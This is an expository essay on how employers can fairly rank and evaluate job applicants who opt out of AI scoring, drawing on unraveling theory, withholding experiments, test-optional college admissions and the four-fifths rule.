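Even a recruiter with plenty of time may mark applicants down for refusing. The recruiter may think that people who expect a good score have little reason to avoid one, so those who refuse probably expect a bad score. Economists have studied this kind of adverse inference since around 1980. It is correct under some conditions, so telling recruiters to be fair will not get rid of it.

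### Why silence looks like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the argument in 1981. The usual illustration, which Grossman had published with Oliver Hart the year before, is a seller with a closed crate of oranges. The buyer knows it holds at most 100 but can't open it before paying. The seller may keep quiet about the number but faces a stiff penalty for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because a buyer who hears nothing will assume there are fewer and offer less. The buyer will then take silence to mean at most 99, so a seller with 99 will speak up too, and so on down to a crate with one orange.

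The same thing can happen with scores. Suppose all 1,000 applicants in the running example have seen their scores and can choose whether to show them to the recruiter. At first, the recruiter assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average score of 60. Everyone above 60 then gains by revealing their score, which lowers the average among those who stay silent.

| Score the recruiter assumes for silent applicants | Who gains by revealing | How many stay silent |
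|---|---|---|
| 60 | Everyone above 60 | 500 |
| 48 | Everyone above 48 | About 210 |
| 39.5 | Everyone above 39.5 | About 85 |
| 32.6 | Everyone above 32.6 | About 35 |

After four rounds, about 965 people have shown their scores, although nobody required them to. Economists call this process unraveling.

In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the law professor Scott Peppet argues that treating a refusal to share data as bad news threatens personal privacy. The American insurer Progressive offered drivers up to 25% off their premiums if they let a device in the car record how they drove. People who brake gently and seldom drive after midnight have good reason to accept. Once enough of them do, Peppet warns, an insurer can treat anyone without a device as a bad risk. Giving people control over their own data doesn't prevent this, because anyone who is free to share data can also be pressured to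 share it. Peppet quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in Leon, Mexico, as saying that opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

An opt-out from automated evaluation is a form of control over data, so Peppet's warning applies to it. But applicants usually decide whether to opt out before they have a score, so they can base the decision only on the score they expect.

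### When the argument fails

Unraveling can stop early, or never start, if revealing the information is burdensome. An applicant does nothing extra to have a CV scored, but recording an interview takes effort, and many people dislike it. An employer that took a refusal to record as a sign of weakness could therefore misjudge some strong candidates.

The process also stops if some people don't know their own result and can't prove that they don't. A buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has few oranges or has never counted them. Peppet doubts that this protects much privacy, because a car rental company, for example, knows that its customers know how fast they are driving. Not knowing should protect applicants better, because few of them know which factors a model uses, so a refusal is weak evidence of what the score would have been.

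A refusal is read as bad news only if the recipient infers that the person has something to hide. Before an American law made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressings put the fat content on the bottle and makers of fattier ones did not. Shoppers had no clear idea how much fat an unlabelled dressing might contain, so they could not tell the fattiest dressings from the middling ones. Similarly, a recruiter who has never wondered why people opt out may not treat a refusal as a bad sign.

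People may withhold good results on principle. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that had made SAT scores optional. The highest scorers revealed their scores, but some applicants in the middle did not. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold respectable scores, and the researchers thought this might be because they shared a belief that the test was unfair. Applicants who object to hiring software may do the same.

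Laboratory evidence also suggests that unraveling is usually incomplete. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), pairs of people played a simple game in which one could disclose private information to the other. Players disclosed favourable information but withheld less favourable information, although the theory predicts that nearly everyone will disclose. A silent player's information was therefore worse than average, but not always the worst possible.

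### What suspicion costs a principled refuser

Suppose 30 of the employer's 60 refusers object to the software on principle and would have averaged 60 points, like everybody else. The other 30 expect to do badly and would have averaged 45. An evaluator who knows this mix, but not who belongs to which half, will expect 52.5 from each refuser. That estimate is correct for the group as a whole, but on average it is 7.5 points too low for the principled refusers and 7.5 points too high for the others.

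The loss shrinks if the evaluator learns a lot from the application. Suppose a recruiter's estimate depends three-quarters on the application and one-quarter on what they expect of refusers in general. An application that would score 87 on its own gets about 80 if the recruiter expects refusers to average 60, and about 78 if the recruiter expects 52.5. The hundredth-best applicant scores about 79, so the recruiter's suspicion alone could keep the refuser from getting an interview.

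Some principled refusers will accept the software to avoid the loss, which increases the loss for those who still refuse. If 10 of them give in, the remaining 50 refusers average 51 and the loss rises to 9 points. If 20 give in, the average falls to 48.75 and the loss rises to 11.25.

Few employers know how many refusers object on principle and how many expect to do badly. A recruiter who wrongly believes that 50 of the 60 refusers expect to do badly will infer an average score of 47.5, a loss of 12.5 points for each principled refuser. A recruiter who doesn't interview refusers may never discover the mistake, because they can't find out how the refusers would have done.

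### Trusting people less for withholding

*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who decline to answer personal questions. The experiments suggest that silence can make someone look worse than the worst possible result would, whereas in the economists' argument it can only make them look equally bad. Akpan (2016), in *Clinton's critical mistake in handling her email release*, gives figures for three of the experiments.

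| Participants | What they chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 126 people choosing a date | Someone who admitted not usually telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease, or someone who declined to answer | 64% chose the one who admitted it |
| 178 people playing employers | An applicant who admitted getting an F, or one who declined to answer | 89% chose the one with the F |
| 103 people imagining that they had smoked marijuana | Admitting it on a job application, or declining to answer | 70% declined |

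Overall, participants preferred the person who admitted something unpleasant about 80% of the time. The grades test is the most striking because the applicant who declined to answer could not have done worse than the one who admitted to an F, the lowest grade. Participants thought both had probably failed, but they rejected the one who declined because they trusted that person less. According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants still preferred people who answered even after learning that the withheld facts were less unpleasant.

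The first experiment showed that people judge others harshly for withholding information. The next two showed that this happens when the withholding is deliberate, and two more traced the harsh judgement to a loss of trust. These results support ADP's practice of using one label for refusals and technical faults.

The remaining experiments tested whether people expect the penalty, and they generally do not. In the marijuana test, most people playing applicants declined to answer, but a similar number of those playing employers preferred an applicant who admitted using drugs over one who declined. An employer therefore can't assume that people who opt out have considered the suspicion it may raise and accepted it.

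Participants made imagined choices and had to pick one of two people. Cait Lamberton, a consumer researcher who was not involved, told Akpan that employers may like a candid applicant without wanting to hire them. The questions also concerned embarrassing facts. Someone who refuses CV scoring has answered everything the employer asked and invited a person to check the answers, which looks much less like hiding something. Many recruiters may share the objection, as most Britons did in the poll reported by TechRadar. The 89% figure could considerably overstate the penalty for refusing software, which the experiments did not measure.

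### What the choice of route reveals

Brian Jabarian, who ran the interview experiment at PSG with Luca Henkel, has since studied how applicants choose an assessor, in a working paper with the economist Pëllumb Reshidi. *Choice as Signal* starts from the idea that applicants pick the assessor they expect to make them look best.

One reason strong and weak applicants might choose differently is that some assessors are more accurate than others. Suppose an applicant needs 79 points to pass. One assessor's scores typically miss the applicant's true level by about 5 points, and another's by about 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, an applicant whose true level is 70 has a 4% chance of passing with the accurate assessor and a 27% chance with the erratic one. For an applicant at 88, the chances are 96% and 73%. The weaker applicant should choose the erratic assessor and the stronger one the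 accurate assessor, so a firm can learn something about an applicant's level from the choice before either interview begins.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes three cases that Jabarian and Reshidi modelled. The table compares each with a process that gives applicants no choice.

| Case | The firm | High-ability applicants | Low-ability applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
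| The firm ignores the choice | Loses | Gain | Gain |
| The firm uses the choice and applicants don't know | Gains | Gain | Lose |
| Both sides know that the choice matters | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

If the firm ignores which interviewer applicants choose, they can use the choice to their advantage and the firm hires more people, including some who don't suit the job. If the firm secretly takes the choice into account, it can correct for this and hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse. Once applicants understand what the firm is doing, they choose more carefully and the gains shrink, but weaker applicants still do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. An option meant to protect applicants can therefore harm those least likely to get the job.

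An employer that promises not to penalize refusal is choosing the first case, and the model implies that it will lose something by doing so. How much it loses depends largely on the human route. If human readers are as accurate as the software, weak applicants gain little by switching to them. Training readers and giving them enough time therefore protects the employer as well as the applicants who refuse, because it removes one reason to suspect those applicants of being weak.

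The paper's results come from a model, and Jabarian and Reshidi's estimates from the PSG data are preliminary. *AI Adoption as Screening Design*, a secondary account, reports that human and AI interviewers were about equally precise on language skills (7.95 and 7.86 on the model's scale), but that AI was more precise on analytical skills (9.66, compared with 7.55 for people). An applicant who is articulate but weak at analysis might therefore prefer a human interviewer, and so might someone who simply dislikes talking to software. Jabarian lists a field experiment with Reshidi and others on automated hiring decisions as still in the design phase.

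#### When the suspicion points the wrong way

Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants at PSG with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. A recruiter there who assumed that weaker applicants avoid the software, and so marked people down for asking for a human, would have penalized slightly better candidates, on average.

Suspicion can also be accurate. *When “Signals” Boomerang* examines a freelance platform that let workers offer clients a guarantee. Clients penalized the workers who offered one, and those workers did perform worse on average. The penalty was smaller for workers with strong reputations, which fits the idea that people rely less on a signal when they have better evidence.

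The two cases differ in many ways, and neither involves refusing a CV score. An employer can't know which case its applicants resemble until it has evaluated refusers fairly and followed what happened to them. Even if refusers turn out to be stronger, the employer shouldn't reward refusal, because that would penalize equally good applicants who accepted the software.

### Comparing the remedies

An employer can try to hide whether someone opted out from the people making the decision, or it can make that choice less informative. Every method has drawbacks, and none is completely secure.

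| Remedy | Main cost | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the choice from evaluators | Interviewers lose the screening results for everyone | Blank scores, late files, remarks by the applicant |
| Forbid evaluators to use it | The employer gives up information that may be accurate | Evaluators who know about the refusal can't forget it |
| Assign routes at random | People who object lose their opt-out | Little, if nobody can choose |
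| Record no reason | The employer learns less about what people object to | Applicants volunteer their reasons |
| Make refusal common | More files for people to read | Extra refusers may be weaker than average |

#### Hiding the choice

Employers can model this on blinding, which means withholding information that could bias an evaluator, such as an applicant's race or age. *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring* (Fath, Larrick and Soll, 2023) reports that blinding policies remain rare and tests ways to get evaluators to blind themselves instead. An employer shouldn't let each evaluator decide whether to see who opted out, because the concealment fails whenever an evaluator chooses to look.

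Interviewers are the easiest to keep from learning who refused automated evaluation. After automated and human screening have both finished, the employer can send them one list of candidates, with no scores or readers' comments. Sending scores for some candidates and comments for others would reveal which route each took, much as the missing percentile rank did on LSAT reports. However, without the screening results, interviewers can't use them to prepare questions for any candidate.

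Readers on the human route are harder to blind. If they receive only refusers' files, they know every applicant has refused. PSG's experiment shows a way to avoid this. Recruiters there "remained blind to the treatment condition", according to Poets&Quants' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. They could presumably tell who had conducted an interview, but that revealed little about the applicant's preference, because fewer than one in five applicants on the human route had asked for it. About 2,900 people asked for a human interviewer, while the researchers had randomly assigned more than 13,500 applications to one. The concealment was probably weaker at the recruitment centres, where a recruiter offered the choice in person.

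#### Using chance as cover

Chicago Booth suggests that rules to protect vulnerable applicants might require screening methods to be assigned arbitrarily. If a lottery decides who gets a human reader, nobody can infer anything about an applicant from the result. But a full lottery would send most people who object to the software to it anyway, so it can't replace an opt-out.

In a partial lottery, the employer honours every refusal and also gives the readers some randomly chosen files from the automated route, with the scores removed. The software still determines the result for these extra applicants, but the readers don't know which files are theirs. The table assumes ten minutes per file and the same mix of refusers as before.

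| Extra files | Total reading time | Average a reader would infer | Loss to each principled refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 52.5 | 7.5 points |
| 60 | 20 hours | 56.3 | 3.8 points |
| 180 | 40 hours | 58.1 | 1.9 points |

Ten extra hours of reading halve the loss. The next 20 hours reduce it by only about two more points, so most employers could stop at 60 extra files. They would have to say in the notice that a recruiter may also read the files of applicants who choose the software. Employers could use the readers' results for the extra files to compare how people and software judge the same applicants.

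#### Forbidding its use

Peppet distinguishes rules against asking for information, rules against revealing it and rules against using it. Rules against asking tend to fail because people with good news volunteer it. If employers may not ask women about marriage or plans for children, women whose answers would please an employer can still volunteer those answers, and silence starts to count against the others. When software screens applicants, those with a high score from another employer's tool could put it on their CVs.

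Governments sometimes forbid people to reveal information. American banks are not allowed to publicize the results of official examinations, because healthy banks would publicize theirs and customers would desert the rest. Peppet thinks a similar ban on what people put in their résumés would be bizarre and unconstitutional. An employer can get much the same effect by deleting volunteered scores before anyone reads the file.

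Peppet considers rules against using certain information the most promising. American judges must tell juries not to hold a defendant's silence against them, and a 2008 law bars health insurers from using genetic information. Such rules are hard to pass, and the genetics law took more than a decade. An employer can quickly adopt one for itself, as in the no-penalty clause, but enforcing it is harder. A recruiter who knows about a refusal may be influenced without realizing it, or may rely on something that accompanies refusal, such as a late file. Peppet gives the example of colleges that promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid but can still favour those who apply early, because they are less likely to need it.

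The rule should also cover software. If the employer later trains a model on its past decisions, and the records include who opted out, the model could learn to give refusers lower scores without anyone intending it.

#### Recording no reason

Asking refusers for a reason restarts the unraveling, even though it lets principled objectors explain that their refusal has nothing to do with ability. If 20 of the 30 principled refusers give a reason that the recruiter believes, the 40 people who gave none average 48.75. The ten principled refusers among them now lose 11.25 points instead of 7.5 because they kept their reasons private. Recruiters also can't verify such reasons, and applicants who expect a low score could claim a principle as easily as anyone else.

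The employer still needs to know what people object to, because an objection may point to a fault in the tool. The employer can ask in an anonymous survey after the hiring round. Some applicants will explain their refusal in a cover letter anyway. Whoever prepares the files can remove those sentences, though that takes time and sometimes spoils the letter.

#### Making refusal common

An employer can infer less from a refusal if many ordinary applicants also refuse. If another 160 people with average scores join the original 60, the 220 refusers average about 58, and each principled refuser loses about two points. Reading the files takes about 37 hours, close to the time needed when 180 files are added at random. Both methods surround refusers with ordinary applicants, but the employer has less control over this method because it can't choose who refuses. If human review gets a reputation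 for being easy, more people who expect a low score will refuse, and the average will fall again.

An employer can at least avoid making refusal look odd. Ackfeld and Güth (2023), in *Personal Information Disclosure under Competition for Benefits*, found that people shared more personal information when they were rewarded for it, and more still when they could compare themselves with their peers. People who had at first disclosed less drove this increase and reported feeling more compelled to reveal information. Stating on the application form that 94% of applicants choose the software could put similar pressure on the people the opt-out is meant to protect.

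## Ranking people who have no automated score

Even if nobody holds a refusal against an applicant, the employer still has to compare people who have a score with people who don't. If the employer never decides where to rank people without a score, its software's default settings will determine their place.

### How hiring software treats a blank

ADP's "Not Available" label conceals why a candidate has no rating, but it doesn't indicate how a recruiter should handle the missing rating. ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ’s* (2026) give selection rates by sex and race from a test on more than 48,000 résumés. Selection rates like these cannot show how people who refuse evaluation fare, because those people have no rating to count.

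Some products make a missing score look like a bad one. Jobvite's *Talent Fit* labels good matches and leaves poor ones unlabeled, partly to keep a low score from prejudicing recruiters. An applicant with no score would therefore look the same as a poor match. Hireology's *AI Match* checks each application for up to ten attributes and sorts candidates by how many it finds. It shows "Not Available" for anyone who applied before June 2026, when Hireology added consent wording to its forms. Recruiters can fill in the checklist for these applicants by hand, but until they do, the applicants have no matches to count and probably appear at the bottom of the list.

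Oracle's *Redwood Experience* lets recruiters sort applications from the highest AI rating to the lowest, so that they spend less time on "low-fit" ones. Where an unrated application appears in such a list can depend on the database. When sorting from high to low, PostgreSQL puts blanks first by default, while MySQL puts them last. An employer can check its own system by submitting a dummy application, opting out and sorting the list.

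Filtering by score can hide unscored people altogether. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025) describes one icon for candidates the software could not grade and another, an R for "Restricted", for anyone who lives in New York City, where the company does not display grades. Candidates get the R because of where they live, not because they refused grading, but a recruiter who filters for the top grades would presumably still see none of them.

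Greenhouse's software comes closest to treating a missing score as a task for a recruiter. According to Greenhouse, it puts people who opt out in a group called "Needs manual review", along with people whose résumés it could not process, and a recruiter must assign them a match category before they can join the other applicants. If someone opts out after being scored, the software deletes the score. But employers decide whether to enable the opt-out and how their staff handle the reviews. A recruiter could still fill every interview place from the "strong match" group before doing any manual reviews.

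#### Privacy International's tests

In early 2026 Privacy International signed up as an employer for free trials of Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that assess applicants algorithmically by default. Two of its staff then applied repeatedly, with identical CVs, to identical copies of two job adverts.

On Talenteria, one person's CV received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the same legal job. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) lists the thresholds the testers later set, which were meant to reject scores below 6, send those from 6 to 9 to an interview folder and send higher ones to an offer folder. Under those thresholds, the same CV could have led to a rejection or an interview. On the running example's 100-point scale, that range would span about 17 points, nearly the gap between the average of 60 and the cut of 79.

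With the thresholds in place, Talenteria left three applications for the legal job in no folder. Privacy International reports that two had scored below 6 and one had scored 7. An employer that opened only the interview folder would have missed the applicant with a 7, who had passed and had not refused automated scoring. Someone who refuses scoring depends even more on the employer noticing unfiled applications, because there is no score to sort theirs by.

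When the tests were run, neither platform let recruiters change a score, so a recruiter who had assessed an applicant personally could not replace the score with their own grade. Talenteria told the testers that it has since updated its models and that recruiters can now override its match scores. Talenteria (2026) also described its product as a tool to support recruiters, not replace them. Manatal did not reply. The tests used two people's CVs on trial accounts, so they can't show how often such faults affect real applicants.

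### Four rules for the same 60 people

The employer in the running example has 100 interview places, 940 applicants with scores and 60 without. The table compares four ways to rank the 60, assuming that they are as able as everyone else and that reading a file takes ten minutes.

| Rule | Interviews for refusers | Refusers' selection rate | Everyone else's selection rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
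| Sort blanks last | 0 | 0% | 10.6% | None |
| Give refusers the average score | 0 | 0% | 10.6% | None |
| Reserve places in proportion | 6 | 10% | 10% | 10 hours |
| Grade both groups on one scale | About 6 | About 10% | About 10% | 43 hours |

Ranking applicants without a score last makes sense only if everyone who refuses is worse than the hundredth-best applicant, which no employer has reason to believe. It also leads to rejections that nobody has considered. The ICO found that efficiency and meaningful human involvement conflicted most noticeably when employers were rejecting people. Applicants can protect themselves only by agreeing to automated evaluation. An employer can exploit the rule by promoting the opt-out, since each person who takes it leaves one fewer applicant to consider.

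**Giving refusers the average score.** An average score puts all 60 refusers at around 500th place, far below the cut. Even if the average is right for the group, individual refusers would differ from it. Sixty ordinary applicants would include about six who score above 79, and none of the six can get through if the employer records each of them as a 60. With 600 places instead of 100, the same rule would let in all 60 refusers, strong and weak, and anyone who expected a low score would benefit from refusing.

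An employer could instead estimate each refuser's score from the rest of the application. Imperfect estimates bunch towards the middle, so too few reach a high cutoff. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the real scores, only about two of the 60 would get 79 or more. Using software to make the estimates would also subject refusers to another automated evaluation. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (2023) describes a selective American university that had used admissions test scores to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools for review. After it made the tests optional, researchers explored sorting applications with a model built on past admissions data, which would also score applicants who had withheld their test results.

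**Reserving places in proportion.** Refusers are 6% of the applicants, so a recruiter reads their files and chooses the best six for the 100 interview places. The software fills the other 94. This is fair if the two groups contain the same share of strong applicants. But if half the refusers expected to do badly and would have averaged 45, as in the earlier example, only three or four of the 60 would meet the standard applied to everyone else. The sixth-best refuser would have scored about 74, so an applicant who expected to score 76, just short on the automated route, could get an interview by refusing. If the refusers were stronger than average, some who met the standard would miss out.

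The employer can exploit this rule through rounding. If nine of 150 applicants refuse and there are ten places, the refusers' share is 0.6 of a place, and an employer that always rounds down will give them none. The employer can avoid this by pooling several similar jobs, or by drawing lots so that the nine, as a group, have a 60% chance of one reserved place.

**Grading both groups on one scale.** The software picks the top fifth of the people it scored, 188 of 940, and a reader picks the top fifth of the refusers, 12 of 60. Other recruiters then grade all 200 files without seeing any scores or knowing who refused, and the best 100 get interviews. About six refusers should get interviews if they are as good as everyone else, with more or fewer if they are better or worse. The method assumes that the reader and the software are equally good at picking people whom the later graders will rate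 highly. The 260 readings would take about 43 hours, or nearly 11 working days for one person reading four hours a day.

Sending all 60 refusers straight to the shared grading would save the work of a first reading, but it would let them skip a filter that everyone else has to pass. If the graders and the software agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.5, about 13 of the 60 (22%) would get interviews, compared with 9% of other applicants. People who understood the process would then refuse just to improve their chances.

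### What happened when admissions tests became optional

American colleges provide the best evidence on ranking people who have a score alongside people who don't. In the 2021–22 admissions season, 95% of the colleges that accept the Common Application, a shared application form, did not require test scores. Many promised not to penalize applicants who withheld them.

Dartmouth College, a selective university, told applicants that it would not second-guess a missing test score. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) compares two years in which Dartmouth required scores with two in which they were optional and 46% of applicants withheld them. The researchers could see about 5,000 of the 26,000 withheld scores because some students had sent them when they took the test and later asked Dartmouth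 not to use them. They weighted these students to represent everyone who withheld a score.

Researchers classed Dartmouth applicants as less advantaged if they would be the first in their family to attend college, lived in a neighbourhood with below-median income or went to a high school among the most disadvantaged fifth in America. Among less-advantaged applicants with SAT scores of at least 1420 out of 1600, Dartmouth admitted about 10.2% of those who submitted their scores and 2.9% of those who did not. More-advantaged applicants gained much less from submitting. The researchers think this is because admissions officers already knew these applicants' schools and could judge their grades without a test.

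Applicants did not know how Dartmouth would read their scores. They could find out that a quarter of its students had scored below 1440, so a 1400 looked weak. But officers compared each score with those of other students at the applicant's school. When scores were required, Dartmouth admitted 8.0% of less-advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, and 3.8% of other applicants in that range. But once submission became optional, the two groups submitted such scores about equally often. Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024), in *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*, estimated that about 1,000 less-advantaged applicants a year were withholding scores above 1400.

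The researchers had hidden scores only for students who had once been willing to send them, and had to assume that these students represented the rest. People who withheld a score may also have had otherwise weaker applications, in which case the blank explains only part of the gap. But applicants with lower scores did slightly better at Dartmouth by withholding them. *Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025), which covers many colleges, found that elite ones enrolled more students with low scores and high grades after tests became optional, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. Withholding can hurt some applicants and help others because a blank hides high and low scores alike. Dartmouth has since gone back to requiring tests.

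#### A model of the missing score

In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) model a college that assumes some score for anyone who doesn't submit one. Applicants then submit only if their real score is higher than the assumed one. The economists interpret a promise not to penalize anyone as a rule of "no adverse inference", under which the college assumes the average score for people with similar applications and ignores that the applicant withheld theirs.

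Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the college assumes a score of 50 for anyone who withholds theirs. Everyone below 50 withholds, and their real average is 25. If the college wants students who score above 40, it will reject them all because that average is too low. It can still keep its promise to treat a blank like a 50 by rejecting everyone who submits a 50. Applicants who scored between 40 and 50 are then rejected, though they would have been admitted if the test were mandatory. But if an applicant's grades are so good that the college needs a test score of only 20, it will admit everyone like them who withholds, including those who scored 5. The model predicts that optional tests help low scorers with strong applications and harm middling scorers with middling ones.

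Dessein and colleagues show that two other ways of filling in a missing score do not last. If the college assumes the average of the scores it receives, everyone below that average withholds, which raises the average and leads more people to withhold, until nobody submits. If it assumes the average of the withheld scores, everyone above that average submits, which lowers the average and leads more people to submit, until everyone does.

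The economists also explain why a college might want some scores hidden. The college attracts less criticism for admitting a talented fencer with no score than one with a low score. A hiring manager could likewise advise a favoured candidate to opt out to avoid having a low score on file. Blind grading by someone other than that manager makes this harder.

### What carries over to a refused AI score

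Students who withhold a test score have usually seen it, but job applicants who refuse automated evaluation usually haven't seen theirs, and Hireology's candidates never see their results even if they accept. So neither of the model's spirals is likely to go far in hiring, and a missing score is weaker evidence of ability than a withheld SAT score. That makes it more reasonable to assume that refusers resemble other applicants, though some will refuse because they expect to do badly. Job applicants will also make more mistakes than Dartmouth's applicants did, because they have to guess both their score and how it will be used. Dartmouth's applicants knew their scores but misjudged how the college would read them.

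The harm at Dartmouth came largely from losing information. SAT scores alone explained about 22% of the variation in students' first-year grades, compared with 9% for high school grades. Software that scores a CV adds no new facts about the applicant, so a recruiter who reads the whole CV has the same evidence. A game, a test or a recorded interview produces new evidence, so the employer has less evidence about someone who refuses it. The employer then needs to replace that evidence, for instance with a live interview or a work sample that measures the same skill.

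Dartmouth's results also suggest which applicants would lose most from having little information in their file. Applicants from high schools that sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications over the four years gained much more from submitting a high score than did applicants from schools it knew well. In hiring, the equivalent may be people with foreign qualifications or experience at small, unfamiliar companies, which readers need time to look up.

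Dessein, Frankel and Kartik's *The Test-Optional Puzzle* proves that, under certain assumptions, a college free to weigh test scores as it likes can do at least as well by requiring them as by making them optional. The college could reproduce the optional policy exactly by requiring every score, asking which applicants would have withheld theirs, and ignoring those scores. The proof fails if being tested is itself a burden, if some people refuse on principle to apply where a test is compulsory, or if admissions officers give scores more weight than the college wants. All three conditions are plausible in hiring. In the experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues, most applicants dropped out when asked to record an interview. An employer can therefore gain from an opt-out by keeping applicants it would otherwise lose, but it should not expect missing scores themselves to improve its choices.

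### Which rule to use

The best rule depends mainly on how many people refuse, how much reading time the employer has and what kind of evidence the score contained.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Limited places, and time to read a longer shortlist | Pass the same share of each group to a shared stage and grade everyone there on one scale |
| Limited places, and time to read only the refusers' files | Reserve places in proportion and choose the best refusers for them |
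| Only a handful of refusers | Grade them alongside scored applicants from just above and below the cut |
| No limit on places, only a standard to meet | Have a reader apply the standard to each refuser, without ranking them |
| The score came from a game, test or recorded interview | Collect equivalent evidence first, then use whichever rule above fits |
| Nobody available to read the files | Do not offer an opt-out |

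If only five people refuse, a reader can grade their files together with those of five scored applicants from just above the cut and five from just below it, with all scores hidden. A refuser who ranks above the middle of the ten scored applicants gets an interview. Reading the 15 files takes two and a half hours, and the employer doesn't have to assume anything about refusers as a group.

The employer should choose its ranking rule before applications open, so that nobody can pick the one that suits a particular candidate. It must also change the software to keep refusers' files in a separate queue, outside the sorted list, and to prevent anyone from closing the round until every file in that queue has a human grade. If the software has only one column for results, the employer should hide the automated scores before the shared grading and enter human grades for everyone, so that refusers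 are not the only people with one.

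## Testing whether the two routes are equivalent

A fair ranking rule can still produce unfair results if the human readers are rushed or too strict, so the employer has to check what happened to the people who refused. Suppose it interviewed 2 of the 60 refusers and 98 of the other 940 applicants, selection rates of 3.3% and 10.4%. The human route may have been unfair to refusers, but they may also have been weaker applicants, or unlucky.

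### What the employer could compare

The selection rate is the easiest result to measure. It should count everyone who opted out, including people who gave up partway. If the human route starts with a long form and 20 of the 60 refusers abandon it, dividing the number selected by the 40 who remain makes the refusers' selection rate look 50% higher than it was.

Counting everyone can also reveal that recruiters never considered some people. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, ran two hiring experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the researchers are affiliated. In one, the platform invited 25,536 applicants for a junior programming job to an AI interview, and 19,133 did not complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist those people but did not consider them. This is the closest evidence so far for Joseph Fuller's warning that nobody would look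 at applicants who refuse, but it is indirect, because these applicants skipped the interview without asking for a human alternative and recruiters had only 35 places to fill.

The selection rate among equally able people is a better measure of equal prospects, but it is harder to obtain because someone has to judge the ability of both groups in the same way.

If an employer measures time to a decision by averaging only the finished cases, it leaves out the files nobody has opened, so a long backlog may not show up. The employer should report both the typical wait and how many files were still unread when the last interview place was filled.

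Either route can require more work. The AI interview at micro1 took 30 to 40 minutes, so a human route that asked only for a CV would have been much less work for applicants. The comparison should also include the employer's work on each route. In the Philippine experiment, recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews conducted by the AI as those conducted by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

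The employer can also follow the people it selects. In their other experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly divided 1,108 people who had completed an AI interview between two sets of recruiters. One set saw a report on the interview, while the other saw only the résumé and a score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Among finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

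That result should concern employers whose human readers have less evidence than the software. The difference in evidence may matter most for people early in their careers. Using the platform's past data, Aka and colleagues measured how often a model ranked someone who passed the final interview above someone who failed. Adding the AI report raised the figure from 62% to 79% for junior roles and from 78% to 86% for others.

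If refusers who reach the interview do much better there than other candidates, the readers may have been too strict, letting through only outstanding refusers and rejecting others who would have passed.

The employer should choose its measures before the round begins, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) published a plan in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* before their experiment in the Philippines. It listed job offers, job starts, retention, and the days until an interview and a decision, and it named the statistical tests they would use.

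### Why equal selection rates can mislead

Suppose a fifth of the applicants on the automated route are strong, and that 40% of strong applicants and 2.5% of the others get interviews. The overall interview rate is then 10%. The table shows what would happen to three groups of 60 refusers.

| Refusers | Their chances on the human route | Interviews expected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 strong, 48 others | The same as on the automated route | 6 | 10% |
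| 6 strong, 54 others | The same as on the automated route | About 4 | 6% |
| 28 strong, 32 others | Half as good | 6 | 10% |

The group with only six strong refusers has a lower selection rate even though the human route is fair to them. The group with 28 strong refusers has the same rate as everyone else even though the human route halves each person's chances. Comparing selection rates therefore doesn't reliably show whether the human route is fair, unless refusers resemble the other applicants.

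Applicants who refuse an automated evaluation may have résumés similar to those of other applicants and still differ in other ways. At micro1, people who skipped the AI interview had résumé scores only 1.4 points lower, out of 100, than those who completed it. Five months later, 16% of a sample of those who skipped it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the interview and *failed*. Aka and colleagues think the people who completed it were searching harder for work. An employer that matched refusers to other applicants by résumé score would have missed this difference.

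### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

An employer can compare selection rates using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the example, the ratio is 3.3% ÷ 10.4%, or 0.32, so refusers were about a third as likely as other applicants to get an interview.

American regulators have used this ratio since 1978 to look for discrimination by race, sex and ethnicity. Under the guidelines reproduced in EEOC (2024), agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence that a selection process harms a group. The rule does not cover people who refuse automated evaluation, but an employer can use it as a rough warning sign.

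The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers, describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more Black applicant instead of a white one would have made the Black selection rate higher than the white rate, so the agencies would not infer discrimination from these figures alone. The disparity in the running example is less sensitive to such a change. Replacing one interviewee with a refuser would raise the ratio only to 0.48, and it would take three such changes to bring it above 0.8.

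Under the same document, people who voluntarily withdraw no longer count as applicants when an employer calculates the ratio. If the employer's system records refusers as having withdrawn, the calculation excludes them, so the ratio cannot show that they were ignored.

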